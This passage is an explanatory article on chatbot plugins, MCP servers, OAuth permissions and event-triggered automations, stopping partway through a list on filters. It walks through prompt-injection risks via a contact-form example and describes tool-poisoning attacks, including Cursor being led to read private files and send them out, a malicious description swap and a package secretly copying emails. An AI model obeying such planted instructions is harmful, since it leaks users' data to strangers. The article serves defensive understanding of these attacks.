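# Third-party plugins and event-triggered automations in chatbots: permissions and prompt injection

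## What chatbot plugins and automations are

A chatbot plugin is a package from an outside company that gives a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT abilities it lacks on its own, like searching a user's files or publishing a website. An event-triggered automation is a standing instruction to the chatbot to do a task whenever something happens in another service, such as an email arriving. Automations do their tasks through plugins, and a plugin often sends the signal that starts them. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so decisions about what plugins may do affect many people's email and shared files.

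Both features raise a security problem because the assistant acts with a user's permissions but chooses its actions partly by reading text written by other people, some of whom may be hostile. Here, "the assistant" means the language model plus the platform software that gives it tools and carries out its requests. In an automation, the user is usually not present when the assistant reads the text.

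### Tool calls and MCP servers

A language model only produces text. To let it act, the platform gives it a list of tools along with the user's request. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's inputs. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The platform executes this request instead of showing it to the user as an answer. A tool call for a file search might contain only the name of the search tool and the words to look for.

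The platform adds the search result to the model's input. The model may then answer the user or make another tool call based on the result. Longer tasks repeat this loop, sometimes dozens of times. Every action passes through the platform's software, so the platform can always refuse a call or ask the user first. But the model also reads whatever a tool returns before choosing its next action.

Most of the tools in a plugin come from an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, through which assistants discover and call tools on outside servers. An MCP server is a program, normally run by the company whose service it opens up, that lists its tools on request and runs them on request. OpenAI's *MCP server*, a documentation page for plugin developers, sets out the exchange in four steps:

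1. The assistant asks the server which tools it has.
2. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs in the form that the schema prescribes.
3. The server checks the call, carries it out and sends back the output.
4. The model reads that output and goes on with the conversation.

A server can also offer data to read, reusable prompt templates and general guidance on how to use it, though plugins mostly rely on tools. The third step happens on the outside company's machines, so the platform can see what it sent and what came back but can't check what happens in between.

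The server is an optional part of a plugin. Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*, a post by a company that hosts MCP servers, lists two other main components. One is a set of skills, which are text files that tell the model when and how to use the service. The other is an interface the user sees inside the conversation. A plugin that doesn't need live data can consist of skills alone.

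### How a user authorizes a connected app

A tool that searches private files needs proof that their owner agreed. Assistants get this proof through OAuth, a standard that lets people authorize a program to act on their account at another service without giving it their password. An outside service that a plugin reaches through OAuth is called a connected app.

For example, the web hosting company Netlify offers a ChatGPT plugin. Its setup guide tells the user to find the app in ChatGPT, select "Connect", sign in with Netlify and allow the connection. In the OAuth process behind these steps, ChatGPT normally sends the user's browser to the other service's login page. After the user logs in, a consent screen shows which program is requesting access and what access it is requesting. If the user agrees, the service sends the browser back with a short-lived code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an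 access token. ChatGPT attaches this token, a string of characters, to every later request, and the service accepts it in place of a password.

A token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail". The service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes allow the requested operation, and refuses the request otherwise. Scopes tend to be broad. "Read mail" usually covers the whole mailbox, and there is no common scope for reading mail only to answer one customer. The service cannot check why the assistant made a request, so it cannot distinguish a search the user wanted from one caused by a stranger's instructions.

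Zuplo's *ChatGPT connectors and apps*, a compatibility page by an API software vendor that cites OpenAI's documentation, says that ChatGPT supports OAuth with a user's consent but not service accounts (accounts that belong to a program rather than a person). A plugin's tools therefore normally act with a particular employee's permissions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) confirms this for the company's own Data plugin, which analyzes business data and runs queries with the connected account's existing permissions. When a user disconnects an app, it loses access immediately, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

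### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Before each step, the platform combines its own rules, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of text for the model. Markers show where each part begins and what kind it is. Developers also train their models to give more weight to the platform's and the user's words than to words in a document. This is a learned tendency, and clever or merely unusual wording can defeat it.

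Databases once had a similar weakness. If a program pasted a visitor's input straight into a database command, the visitor could type a command of their own and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never parses the input as a command. The language models behind today's assistants, however, receive instructions and data in the same stream and the same language, and use context to tell them apart.

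Prompt injection is text in the data an assistant reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. People also use the term for users who try to override the rules of their own chatbot, but the concern with plugins is indirect prompt injection, where somebody other than the user plants the text. The model has to understand requests in the data without obeying them, except where the user wanted them obeyed. It can't just ignore them all, because legitimate data is full of requests. An assistant that could not recognize "please send the invoice again" as a request would be useless for sorting customer mail.

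InfoQ (2025) reports that when OpenAI first let ChatGPT change data through MCP, it called the mode "powerful but dangerous" and told developers to watch for prompt injection and to confirm every write action before execution. ChatGPT supported this with an approval prompt, a request for the user to confirm a tool call before the platform executes it, so following the advice requires a user to be present.

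### From the first plugins to event-started automations

OpenAI has used the word "plugin" for two different products. The first, launched in March 2023, let ChatGPT call a small number of outside services, and OpenAI shut it down the following year. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT whose builders could add "actions", meaning calls to an outside service that the builder described to the model. GPTs are now being phased out too, at least for large customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) record that affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create new GPTs on October 26, 2026, and direct users to a tool named Plugin Creator instead.

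ChatGPT's current line of integrations began with apps, which OpenAI announced on October 6, 2025 in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). Earlier integrations had used OpenAI's own formats. Apps instead ran on MCP, to which OpenAI added interactive displays, login and a payment protocol, according to The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents*. The first partners included Booking.com, Canva, Spotify and Zillow. In December 2025, OpenAI opened submissions to all developers, subject to review, and added an app directory.

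A separate collection of plugins developed around Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, from March 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI merged the two under the name "plugins". Alpic notes that existing apps kept working without changes because a plugin wraps the app's existing MCP server. Older documents that refer to apps or connectors mostly describe the same technology.

On August 25, 2026, OpenAI announced tasks that start in response to activity in Gmail, the workplace chat service Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. When setting up a task, the user reviews the trigger, the condition that an event must meet, and the instruction (Batista, 2026, *ChatGPT agora pode reagir a e-mails, mensagens do Slack*). According to OpenAI's help page on tasks, a user who has installed the plugin and connected the app must still create the task.

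The second stage came on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI announced plugin extensions and support for MCP Events at DevDay, its developer conference. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes plugin extensions as full apps inside ChatGPT, with their own sidebar entries and panels. MCP Events is a proposed addition to the protocol that lets any plugin notify ChatGPT of an event. Previously, only the three services from August could do this. In an example from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), a new task appears on a project board, and ChatGPT reads the linked documents and drafts a plan even if the user is away.

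Press accounts of that day differ on how users approve plugin permissions. IT之家 reports that users approve access one plugin at a time for the plugins they choose. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* says that a user can separately approve each permission a plugin requests, which would give much finer control.

Other companies sell comparable products:

- Anthropic's assistant Claude reaches outside services through MCP connectors, and its coding tool Claude Code has plugins close enough in design that OpenAI's *Plugins*, the index of its developer documentation, includes a guide to converting them.
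- Google's Gemini works with connected apps such as Gmail and Drive, and Google's Workspace Studio lets business users build automations that start from an event such as a new email.
- Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build agents that use connectors to outside services and that an event can start without a user's prompt.

### The form automation

An illustrative example can show how an automation works from installation to action. It describes no particular company but is modelled on a real integration. Netlify's *Changelog* announces that users can subscribe to Netlify events from ChatGPT, including a successful deploy (the publication of a new version of a site), a failed build and a new form submission. Firerun's *Netlify Events Can Now Trigger ChatGPT Automations* (2026) dates the entry to October 7, 2026, eight days after DevDay. Netlify does not name the protocol in the entry,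 but the timing suggests an early use of MCP Events.

Netlify's own suggestion for forms is an automation that reviews new submissions and flags the ones that need a follow-up. The example here adds two steps that a sales team might well want. An employee has connected three apps to the assistant: Netlify, a drive that holds the company's customer records, and the team's chat. Her instruction is to look up each person who fills in the website's contact form and to post a short summary for the team. A run then goes like this:

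1. A visitor types a name, an email address and a message into the form and submits it.
2. Netlify notifies the assistant. The data delivered with the notice is the event payload. It may include the visitor's message, and if it does not, the assistant fetches the message through the Netlify plugin.
3. The platform starts a run, and the model reads the employee's instruction together with the visitor's text.
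4. The model calls the drive's search tool with the visitor's name or address. The platform executes the call with the employee's token, and the matching records join the text in front of the model.
5. The model writes the summary and calls the chat tool to post it.

This run is unattended, meaning no person is watching it or can interrupt it before it acts. When it works well, it saves the team a few minutes per inquiry. The steps are ordinary, and each of the three permissions has an obvious purpose.

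But anyone on the internet can write the text that starts the run, because the form is on a public website and requires no account. The August triggers are more mixed in who can write that text. A Slack trigger fires on messages in a channel to which someone has added ChatGPT, so the writers are mostly colleagues. Strangers can send email, but a Gmail trigger can filter by sender. A contact form is meant for people the company does not know yet, so accepting only known senders would defeat its purpose, and visitors can enter any address they like.

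Firerun calls form submissions the riskier of the Netlify events because they carry visitors' personal data. That privacy concern is fair, but a dishonest visitor is a harder problem, since the model receives his message in the same run as the customer records and a tool for posting messages.

The Netlify plugin can do more than report events. OpenAI's directory page describes tools that set up and deploy sites and manage access controls and environment variables (settings where developers often keep passwords and keys). The form automation needs none of these tools. Whether the model can still use them during a run depends on what a plugin includes when a user installs it.

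## What a plugin can see and do inside the assistant

A user who installs a plugin gets everything in it, including parts that a given task doesn't need. The developer can offer each tool to the model, to the plugin's own panel (its interface inside ChatGPT) or to both. The default is both, according to OpenAI's *Reference*, a technical page for plugin developers. So unless the user, an administrator or the platform limits the available tools, a model reading a stranger's message may also have a tool for publishing a website.

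The parts of a plugin differ in what they receive, what they return and how much of it the model reads:

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Nothing (it is a text file) | Nothing by itself | The text, when a task calls for it |
| Server instructions | A connection from ChatGPT | General guidance on the server's tools | The guidance |
| Tool | Inputs written by the model, plus details that ChatGPT adds about the user | A result with visible and hidden fields | The tool's name, description and schema, and the visible fields of the result |
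| Panel | Tool inputs and results, the user's clicks, files the user picks | A display, further tool calls, messages | Any text the panel adds to the conversation |

### Skills, server instructions and tools

A skill has no effect until the model follows it. For example, a Netlify skill might include an instruction to read the build log before suggesting a fix for a failed build. The model would then read the log with whatever tools it has.

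Server instructions work in a similar way but come from the MCP server, which sends them when ChatGPT connects. ChatGPT began to read them in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. A tool description covers a single operation, while server instructions cover matters that concern several tools, such as which tool the model should call first.

When the model calls a tool, the plugin's server receives the inputs the model wrote. ChatGPT can add the user's language, a hint about the user's browser or device, and an approximate location, which may include the city and coordinates. It also sends anonymized identifiers for the user and the conversation. These let a developer recognize calls from the same person and group calls from one conversation, even if the plugin requires no login.

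The server receives only what the model puts into the inputs, not the conversation itself. But the developer writes the schema for those inputs, and so partly controls how much the plugin learns. A weather tool with one field for a city will get a city. If the developer adds a "background" field, the model may well fill it with a summary of the user's travel plans.

A tool result can have three fields. ChatGPT passes two of them, structured data and ordinary content, to both the model and the panel, and these also appear in the conversation's transcript. It passes the third, metadata, only to the panel. A customer database could use the metadata field to display a full record in its panel while the model receives just a name and an account status. A manipulated model could not leak the rest of that record from the result, because it would never have received it. But the developer decides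 which data go in each field, and the user cannot change this.

### How a panel works

A panel is a small web page that runs in an iframe, a frame in which a browser shows one page inside another. ChatGPT follows an open standard called MCP Apps, so the same panel can also run in other assistants that support the standard. OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* describes how the pieces fit together:

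1. The developer links a tool to a panel by putting the panel's address in the tool's metadata.
2. The model calls the tool, and ChatGPT loads the panel's code from the MCP server into the iframe.
3. ChatGPT sends the panel the tool's inputs and its result. If the call needs approval, the panel gets the inputs only after the user has approved.
4. The user works in the panel, and the panel sends requests back to ChatGPT.

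The panel and ChatGPT exchange these messages over a bridge, a channel for structured messages between two pages that cannot read each other's contents. The browser's sandbox, the set of restrictions on the iframe, stops the panel's code from copying the rest of the conversation off the screen, so the code has to request anything it needs from ChatGPT.

The sandbox does not protect the user's data from the developer. Panels may contact internet domains that the developer has declared in advance, which can include the developer's own server. Anything ChatGPT passes to the panel, or the user types into it, can reach the developer without the model reading it.

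Over the bridge, a panel can do four things that matter for security:

- **Call a tool.** OpenAI's sample panel for rolling dice has a "Re-roll" button that calls the dice tool directly, so the model takes no part in the decision.
- **Send a message.** The panel can ask ChatGPT to post a follow-up message that the panel's code wrote.
- **Add to the model's context.** The panel can tell the model which item the user has selected, so that a request like "delete this one" makes sense. The same function can carry any other text.
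- **Request files.** The panel can open ChatGPT's file library. For each file the user picks, it gets a name, a type and an identifier, which it can exchange for a temporary download link.

The text that a panel adds to the model's context is the least visible of these. A user can look at the panel and read the whole conversation without seeing it. Developers can use this function to keep the model up to date, but a dishonest developer could also use it to give the model instructions halfway through a task.

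The display also doesn't reliably show what the model has read. OpenAI advises developers to keep the tools that fetch data separate from the tools that display it. In its example, a user wants homes in a certain school zone, but the property service can't filter by school. The model fetches a broad list, reads the details of every home on it, and passes only the homes that fit to the panel the user sees.

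Nobody looks at a panel during an unattended run, so the Netlify tools in the form automation have to work without one. Netlify could still use its panel to make the automation safer by offering its publishing tool only to the panel, so that a model misled by a form message could not call it. The current setting for this is fairly new. In July 2026, OpenAI deprecated an older setting that hid a tool from the model but did not make clear whether the panel could still use it.

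### Sidebar entries, side panels and file viewers

IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (2026) lists three additions in the September 2026 plugin extensions: an entry for the plugin in ChatGPT's sidebar, interactive panels where users can work while they chat, and viewers for the file types a product supports.

A sidebar entry lets the user open the plugin directly instead of waiting for the model to call one of its tools. Before the user has asked the model anything, the service can display its data and start tool calls in response to clicks. For instance, a project management plugin could open on the user's task board.

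A panel beside the conversation suits longer work, such as editing a document with the model's help, because it stays in view as the conversation continues. The developer's code can track what the user does in the panel and send changes to the model through the bridge as they happen.

A file viewer plugin needs a file's contents to display it, as with a design file or a spreadsheet. A user who only wants to look at a file may not realize that opening it also gives the contents to an outside company's code.

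Showing a plugin in the sidebar doesn't change the scopes of its access token, so the Netlify plugin could do no more to a Netlify account from there than it could before. But more of the user's work then passes through the developer's code.

OpenAI has also relaxed its rules on what a panel may contain. In August 2026, it strongly discouraged developers from embedding other web pages in their panels. Plugins that did so faced extra manual review and were often not approved for broad distribution. By October, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the rules for its public directory, allowed plugins to embed pages from their own domain, including complete editors and admin interfaces. Developers must still justify each embedded page, and review may take longer.

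This suits the new extensions because a company can show its existing product in ChatGPT instead of building a second version. It also makes review less reliable, because an embedded page is part of a live website, which the developer can change after a reviewer has looked at it.

Shipper reports that ChatGPT now recommends plugins automatically during conversations, though users still choose which ones to use. This gives developers a commercial reason to write descriptions that make the model more likely to recommend their plugins. According to Alpic, a plugin may also include browser extensions and templates for scheduled tasks. In a template, the developer writes a standing instruction that later runs as if the user had written it.

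### Dishonest and altered plugins

Everything a plugin developer writes for the model joins the same stream of text as the user's request. A tool description is part of the assistant's setup, unlike hostile text from third parties, such as a message in a web form. The model has to rely on the description to use the tool, and a dishonest developer can exploit this by adding instructions unrelated to the tool.

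The security company Invariant Labs (2025) demonstrated this attack in *MCP Security Notification* and called it "tool poisoning". It built a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but whose description contained an instruction to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. The coding assistant Cursor complied. The tool's code did not have to break into anything, because Cursor read the files with its own legitimate access and sent them in what looked like a routine call.

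The form automation could fail in the same way. Suppose the employee also installs a plugin that tidies up phone numbers, and its description says it needs the full customer record for accuracy. The model might then search the drive for the record and send it to the phone number service. Netlify, the drive and the team's chat would all have worked as intended, and the employee would see a correct summary with a neatly formatted number.

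*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li, Fallahzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an early, rough idea of how common such descriptions are. The study covered 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of the servers scanned for it, and ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent. A scanner's warning doesn't prove bad intent, and open-source collections include many hobby projects that no directory has reviewed, so the figures are weak evidence about the share of bad plugins in ChatGPT's directory. The vulnerabilities matter even when the developer is honest, because an attacker who takes over a server can write to the model in the developer's name.

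A plugin can also start out harmless and become malicious later. Invariant Labs demonstrated a server that offered a harmless tool and, after the user approved the tool, replaced its description with a malicious one.

In September 2025, *First Malicious MCP in the Wild*, by the security company Koi Security, reported a real case involving a package called postmark-mcp. The package let assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark, though Postmark had not made it. Fifteen versions worked normally, but the next secretly copied every outgoing email to an address its developer controlled. No one had to deceive the model, which called the email tool correctly, because the tool itself did the copying.

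### What directory review can catch

OpenAI reviews plugins before it lists them in its directory. Developers must verify their identity and publish a privacy policy. If the plugin requires a login, they must also supply a demo account with sample data. Each tool needs a description that matches its behavior. OpenAI scans skills automatically, and developers can appeal when the automated review flags how they labelled a tool's actions. OpenAI may remove an approved plugin that later breaks the rules.

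OpenAI's August 2026 rules already banned descriptions that push the model to prefer one plugin over another. By October, OpenAI had added a ban that closely fits tool poisoning. Plugin and tool metadata may not contain instructions, even encoded ones, to seek secrets, transfer data without authorization, override the platform's safeguards or conceal behavior.

Another new rule requires developers to list each operation as a separate tool. Without it, a developer could submit one general-purpose tool that looks up and runs operations no reviewer has seen.

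Approval also freezes a plugin's tool metadata, so the developer can't change the tools' names, descriptions or schemas without resubmitting the plugin. This is a good defense against the kind of switch Invariant Labs demonstrated, because the model still receives the descriptions OpenAI approved.

But the freeze does not cover the code on the developer's server. A server with a tool described as "sends an email" could start copying every message to someone else, as postmark-mcp did, and the frozen description would still be accurate, though incomplete. OpenAI also can't freeze tool results, because the server writes new ones for each call. The model reads those results, so a developer who can't put a hostile instruction in a description could put it in a result instead.

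Another weakness of review is that the developer knows when it is happening. A server can recognize the demo account and behave well while the reviewer is using it. Plugins that a company builds for its own staff, or that a developer is still testing, never go through the public directory.

I would not conclude from this that review is useless.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned developer to return under another name, and frozen descriptions prevent the easiest attack. Beyond that, users mostly have to trust the company that runs the server, much as they do with any online service that holds private data.

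### What plugins collect without any attacker

Honest plugins can still take more data than they need, and OpenAI's directory rules are meant to limit this. A tool may request only the inputs its task requires. It may not request the full chat history or a precise location, and its results should leave out session identifiers and timestamps unless the user's request depends on them. Developers may not collect payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers or login credentials.

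Some of these rules are hard to apply. Netlify's plugin manages environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, yet OpenAI lists it in the directory. Presumably the ban on credentials does not cover secrets that a customer already stores with the hosting company. Reviewers must judge this for each plugin, usually without seeing what the developer later does with the data.

Researchers found wide gaps between rules and practice on earlier versions of the platform. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined the first generation of ChatGPT plugins in *LLM Platform Security*. They worked out which attacks were possible between users, plugins and the platform, then looked for existing plugins whose design would allow them. Some plugins, for example, asked users for credentials to the users' own servers. The researchers did not claim that these developers meant harm, and they aimed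 to show which risks were real rather than to estimate how common they were.

In *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*, Jaff, Wu, Zhang and Iqbal (2024) studied nearly 120,000 GPTs, the next generation of plugins, and the roughly 2,600 distinct actions through which those GPTs called outside services. They used a language model to sort the data fields in each action's specification by type and compare them with the developer's privacy policy. Some actions collected data that OpenAI prohibited, including passwords. Only 5.8 percent of actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

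The method shows what data an action was built to receive but doesn't measure what users sent. A language model can also misread a vague privacy policy. The study predates the current directory and its rules, so its percentages can't be used as estimates for today's plugins. Still, the low disclosure rate is a reason not to treat a published privacy policy as proof of what a plugin collects.

The same study found that when one GPT contained several actions, an action could be exposed to as much as 9.5 times more data than it collected alone, because all of them worked within the same conversation. The form automation combines services on purpose, sending details from the drive to the team's chat because the employee asked for a summary there. Someone who read the two plugins' privacy policies separately would not learn that customer records now pass from one company to the other every time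 a visitor fills in the form.

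## How an event in a connected app starts a run

A run can start when the user sends a message, at a scheduled time, or when an event occurs in a connected app. When the user sends a message, she chooses when the run starts and what the message says, and she is normally there to read the answer. With a schedule, she chooses the time in advance, such as eight every morning, and the model reads whatever has arrived by then. With an event trigger, other people determine when the run starts. In the form automation, a visitor decides when and how often the assistant runs, and writes part of what it reads.

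Scheduled runs can also process hostile text, since a morning inbox summary covers email from strangers, but those strangers can't make a daily run happen more often. Each form submission starts its own run, so a visitor whose first message has no effect can reword it and try again a minute later.

A schedule can imitate an event trigger if it repeats often enough. An assistant that checked the form every five minutes would run 288 times a day, and each run would use model time, usually to find nothing. *MCP Events* (Alexander, 2026), a design sketch for adding events to the protocol, makes it a principle that the client's ordinary software watches for events and the model runs only when one arrives. In MCP, the client is the program on the assistant's side, which here means ChatGPT's platform software.

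### The status of MCP Events

Alexander's sketch dates from February 19, 2026. The Model Context Protocol project kept it in an incubation repository, a public workspace for ideas that the project calls exploratory, not official specifications. Reviewers discussed the sketch with Alexander, who posts as pja-ant, on the GitHub page *Add Events design sketch proposal* (pja-ant, 2026). By June, the discussion had changed how servers sign events, who creates the signing secret, and what a server must check before sending anything.

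The formal version is SEP-3415, "Events Extension". Changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are made through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. An MCP project index, as of November 28, 2026, lists the proposal as created on October 5 and its status as "Final". By December 1, the responsible working group's charter listed both the proposal and a separate repository for the extension.

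The proposal is marked "Final," but the extension can still change. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP guidelines*, the first accepted proposal moves an extension to beta and a second moves it to stable. The index lists only one accepted proposal for events, so the extension should be in beta. The working group's charter also sets further goals, including reference implementations in at least two of the main MCP software libraries and tests that check whether a product conforms.

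OpenAI announced ChatGPT's support on September 29, six days before SEP-3415 was created, so early integrations such as Netlify's appeared while the specification was still changing. The sketch and its revisions are still a good guide to how the mechanism works, but the extension may use different names and rules from those described below.

### Polling, streaming and webhooks

Alexander describes three ways for an event to get from the server to the client:

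| Mode | How the event arrives | What the server must remember | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | The client asks for news at intervals that the server suggests | Nothing from one request to the next | Simple servers, and clients that no outside server can reach |
| Streaming | The client opens a connection, and the server sends events through it | The subscription, until the connection closes | Programs on one computer, or clients that can stay connected |
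| Webhook | The server sends a web request to an address that the client supplied | The subscription, the address and a secret | Remote services and clients that run in the cloud |

Polling is the easiest to build but adds a delay. In Alexander's example, the server's requested interval between polls is 30 seconds for email and 60 seconds for incident reports. Streaming removes the delay but requires a connection that stays open. The server sends a message at least every 30 seconds to show that the connection is still working, and a client that receives nothing for about a minute should reconnect.

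A cursor, which is a bookmark in the server's list of events, lets the client resume after an interruption. The client sends back the last cursor it received, and the server continues from that point if it has kept the events that followed. Some services keep no history, so events that occur during an interruption are lost. A sales team that relied on the form automation alone could miss an inquiry without noticing.

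Having three modes makes the protocol larger, and one reviewer suggested using webhooks only as a backup when a stream fails. In pja-ant's view, no single mode can replace the others, because a program on a laptop has no public address for a webhook and a busy cloud service can't hold a connection open for every user. A server doesn't have to support all three modes, but a client can't subscribe to an event unless it and the server share a mode for that event.

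For events, ChatGPT supports webhooks, including verification of the callback address (the address where the server sends events), but not polling or streaming. A plugin whose server only answers polls can't use events to start a task in ChatGPT. This is a small burden for most companies with an online service, since many already send webhooks to other business software.

Webhooks need more protection than the other modes. When a client polls or opens a stream, it contacts a server it already knows. With a webhook, the server contacts the client, so anyone who learns the callback address can send it a request and claim to be Netlify. A dishonest client could also give the server someone else's address and make the server flood that address with events. Much of the draft's webhook design deals with these two risks.

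### From subscription to run

With webhooks, the sequence in the draft goes as follows:

1. **The client asks for the list of event types.** For each one, the server returns a name, a description and the delivery modes. It also returns two schemas. One specifies the arguments a subscriber may set, such as filters, and the other specifies the payload.
2. **The client subscribes.** It sends the event's name, the chosen arguments, a callback address and a secret. The server must check that this user may receive those events. A Slack server, for instance, has to check that the user has access to the channel in question.
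3. **The server verifies the address.** It sends a challenge there and waits for the right response. A server may skip this for addresses on a list it already trusts.
4. **The server sends a signed webhook whenever a matching event occurs.** It keeps the subscription only for a limited time, and the client has to renew it.
5. **The client checks the signature, stores the event and acknowledges it.** The platform then starts the model with the payload and the user's standing instruction.

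The server in this sequence is often only a relay. An MCP server for a code-hosting service might receive webhooks from that service and forward each one to the matching subscribers. An event can therefore go through several companies' machines before the model reads it.

The receiver acknowledges an event before the model has finished, because a run can take minutes and the sending server times out sooner. Saurabh Sahni, who works on Slack's platform, told pja-ant that Slack gives a receiver three seconds to respond before it counts the delivery as failed. Slack then retries up to three times: almost immediately, after one minute and after five minutes. The working group leaned toward letting each server set its own timeout.

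Retries can produce duplicates. If the client's acknowledgment gets lost, the server resends an event the client already has. Each event carries an identifier so that the client can discard the second copy. Without the identifier, the form automation would look up the same visitor twice and post two summaries to the team's chat.

The draft's steps end at the client because MCP governs only the exchange between client and server. The platform decides what text to put around the event when presenting it to the model, whether to mark the visitor's message as data, and which tools to offer for the run. Two products could therefore implement the protocol equally well and still differ greatly in how easily a hostile message redirects them.

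### The form automation as a subscription

If the employee told ChatGPT to watch the contact form, the platform would send Netlify's MCP server a request like the one below. The names and values are invented, and the format is simplified from the one in the draft.

```json
{
  "name": "form.submitted",
  "arguments": {
    "site": "company-website",
    "form": "contact"
  },
  "delivery": {
    "mode": "webhook",
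    "url": "(callback address at OpenAI)",
    "secret": "(long random value)"
  },
  "cursor": null
}
```

The empty cursor means "start from now", so the employee won't get a run for every message in the form's history. The request doesn't contain her instruction, so Netlify can tell that ChatGPT has asked for events from the form, but not that ChatGPT will search the customer records or post to the team's chat.

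When a visitor submits the form, the server might send this:

```json
{
  "eventId": "evt_4821",
  "name": "form.submitted",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-12T09:14:05Z",
  "data": {
    "form": "contact",
    "visitorName": "Dana Reyes",
    "visitorEmail": "dana@example.com",
    "message": "We have 40 staff. What does the annual plan cost?"
  },
  "cursor": null
}
```

Here the cursor is empty because the imaginary server keeps no history to resume from. By the time the model starts, the platform holds text from several authors:

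| Text | Author |
|---|---|
| The instruction to look up each visitor and post a summary | The employee |
| The choice of site and form | The employee, from options that Netlify defined |
| The callback address and the secret | ChatGPT's platform |
| The event's identifier, name and time, and the name of the form | Netlify's server |
| The visitor's name, email address and message | The visitor |

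The message field is the obvious place for hostile text, but the name field may also accept a whole paragraph unless the website limits its length. Email has the same problem. In Alexander's example of an email event, the payload contains a message number and an arrival time that the mail service generates, and a subject line where the sender can write anything.

Up to this point, the visitor's text sits in separate fields, so ordinary software can tell exactly which characters the visitor wrote. But nothing in Alexander's examples marks a field as containing a stranger's words. To treat the message differently from the timestamp, a platform would have to know what each server's fields mean. It could instead treat the whole payload as hostile text from a stranger, which is safer and much easier to do for thousands of plugins.

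### What the signature proves

The draft follows Standard Webhooks, an existing convention for signing such requests. The server joins the event's identifier, the time of sending and the full body of the request, and puts the result through a function called HMAC-SHA256 together with the secret:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, identifier + "." + time + "." + body)

The output is a short code sent with the event. The client, which knows the secret, repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. Someone without the secret can't produce a matching code, and changing a single letter of the body changes the code completely. Because the time is part of the calculation, an attacker who has recorded a genuine delivery can't resend it later with a new date. Clients should reject any delivery more than five minutes old.

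In the form automation, a valid signature shows ChatGPT that the event came from a holder of the secret, which should be Netlify's server, and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show that the text is safe. Netlify's server signs the whole body, including whatever message the visitor submitted, so a hostile message sent through the public form also arrives with a valid signature.

This limit is easy to overlook because signatures do stop someone who has discovered the callback address from sending made-up events. An attacker has to go through the website instead. That is a real obstacle with a private incident system, which the attacker would first have to get into, but anyone can submit a message through a public contact form.

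Reviewers discussed whether the server or the client should create the secret. At first the server did, as payment and code-hosting services commonly do. In April, pja-ant argued for the client instead, because a secret made by the server proves only that the server sent the event. An attacker could open a subscription with a victim's callback address, and the victim would receive genuine, correctly signed events it never requested. If the client makes the secret, its receiving software can recognize events from its own subscriptions and ignore events from any others.

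Letting the client choose the secret also helps large platforms, which can calculate each subscription's secret from one master secret. The machine that receives events can then check the first delivery without waiting for another machine to pass the new secret along. One reviewer preferred secrets from the server because a careless client might choose a weak one. The draft later required secrets of 24 to 64 bytes and required servers to reject any others. At the time, pja-ant was about 30 percent confident in client-chosen secrets, but the draft adopted them within weeks.

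Even then, a client-made secret only lets the victim ignore unwanted events after they arrive, and pja-ant corrected the draft's reasoning on this in May. The challenge in step three, which the draft had previously left as an open question, prevents the events from being sent. An attacker who enters OpenAI's address, or a hospital's, can't make the machine there give the right response, so the server never starts sending.

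### Advice on untrusted payloads

Alexander's sketch lists as a design principle that event payloads are untrusted data, and it requires the specification to state explicitly that they carry the same prompt injection risks as tool results. A message a stranger submits through a form would deserve the same suspicion whether it arrived in an event or the model fetched it with a search.

A reviewer asked what applications should do about this, and what guidance MCP already gave for tool results. pja-ant replied that MCP was "a bit vague on this", perhaps on purpose, and suggested that in practice it could mean scanning for prompt injection or keeping audit logs.

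Neither suggestion does much to prevent harm by itself. A scanner looks for text that resembles an attack, so it can miss new wording and flag innocent messages. An audit log helps a company work out what happened after the assistant has posted the wrong thing. The draft's rules for delivery are much firmer. The client must check the signature, the server must verify the address, and the connection must be encrypted. But these rules don't cover how a plugin developer should handle the message.

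A decent argument for leaving the matter to the platforms is that a fixed rule about wording or scanning could soon be out of date. A protocol can specify how two machines exchange an event, and a test can check whether they do it correctly. But how a model reacts to text depends on the model, its instructions and its tools, which differ between products and change every few months.

A tool result normally enters a task that is already under way, often with the user watching, whereas an event payload can start the task, and in an unattended run nobody sees it before the model does. The protocol could help, for instance by letting servers mark which fields contain text from outsiders, and this would not require predicting how models behave. Netlify could mark the parts of a form submission that the visitor typed, which ChatGPT would otherwise have to infer.

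### What filters can keep out

Filters are the most useful protection that the subscription itself offers. A subscription's arguments can limit which events the server sends, so excluded events never leave the server. In Alexander's email example, the subscriber can restrict events to senders at one company's domain. A message from any other address then doesn't start a run, and the model never reads it in this automation.

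How much a filter protects depends on who controls the detail it checks:

- **Sender.** A filter for colleagues' addresses shuts out most strangers. It is only as reliable as the mail service's checks against forged addresses, and it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a colleague's account or a colleague forwards a hostile message.
- **Channel.** A chat trigger limited to one channel can fire only for people who may post there, which in a channel shared with suppliers includes outsiders.
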